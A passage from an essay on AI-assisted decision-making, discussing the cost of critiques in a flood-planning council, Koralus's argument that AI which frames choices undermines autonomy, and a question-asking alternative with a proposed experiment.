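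Critiques also give the council more to read. If four plans take ten minutes each to read and three critics each write a five-minute critique of every plan, the reading time grows from 40 minutes to 100. Replies from the proposers would add more. The critics could argue among themselves and pass on only the points that could change the choice, with a link to the full debate. But whoever selects those points would then have some of the power that the competition was supposed to spread out. To limit that power, the council could let each critic send the council one objection that nobody else may edit.

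### Asking questions instead of arranging choices

Even an honest shortlist leaves people choosing from options that somebody else has arranged. Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, argues that this threatens people's autonomy, in the sense of their judgements being their own. Koralus accepts that people need help, because too many choices can leave them unable to act, but objects to AI that steers them towards a particular choice through defaults or framing. When an AI keeps ruling out alternatives in advance, people get fewer chances to consider the merits of those alternatives. People also discover what they value partly by making decisions. If an AI steers each person differently, people have no shared experience to discuss or complain about.

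Koralus wants AI to behave more like a good philosophy tutor, who raises the important questions and lets students reach their own view. The aim is for people to reach judgements that would stay the same if they considered further relevant questions. By contrast, someone ordering dinner in a hurry might pick the dish an app highlights as most popular, for fear of missing out. With time to reflect, they might decide that popularity had nothing to do with what they wanted to eat.

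An AI that asks questions can steer people too, because somebody has to decide which questions to ask. A council asked "How much would each plan cost?" would weigh the plans differently from one asked "Who could drown?" Koralus recognises that questions can manipulate, and requires the AI itself to be trying to find the truth. That is demanding, and a user may find it as hard to check as the fairness of a shortlist. Questions also take time, which a battle manager with a minute to decide doesn't have. Koralus makes a philosophical case and does not test whether an AI tutor would leave people with better or more independent judgements.

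A flood council has time for both approaches. Before it sees any plans, an AI could ask each member what a flood must never reach and who would find it hardest to evacuate. Somebody would probably mention the hospital, and the proposers could then treat protecting it as a criterion from the start. Researchers could test this by giving some councils the questions and then the shortlist, giving others only the shortlist, and comparing how many councils in each group notice that a plan leaves the hospital exposed.
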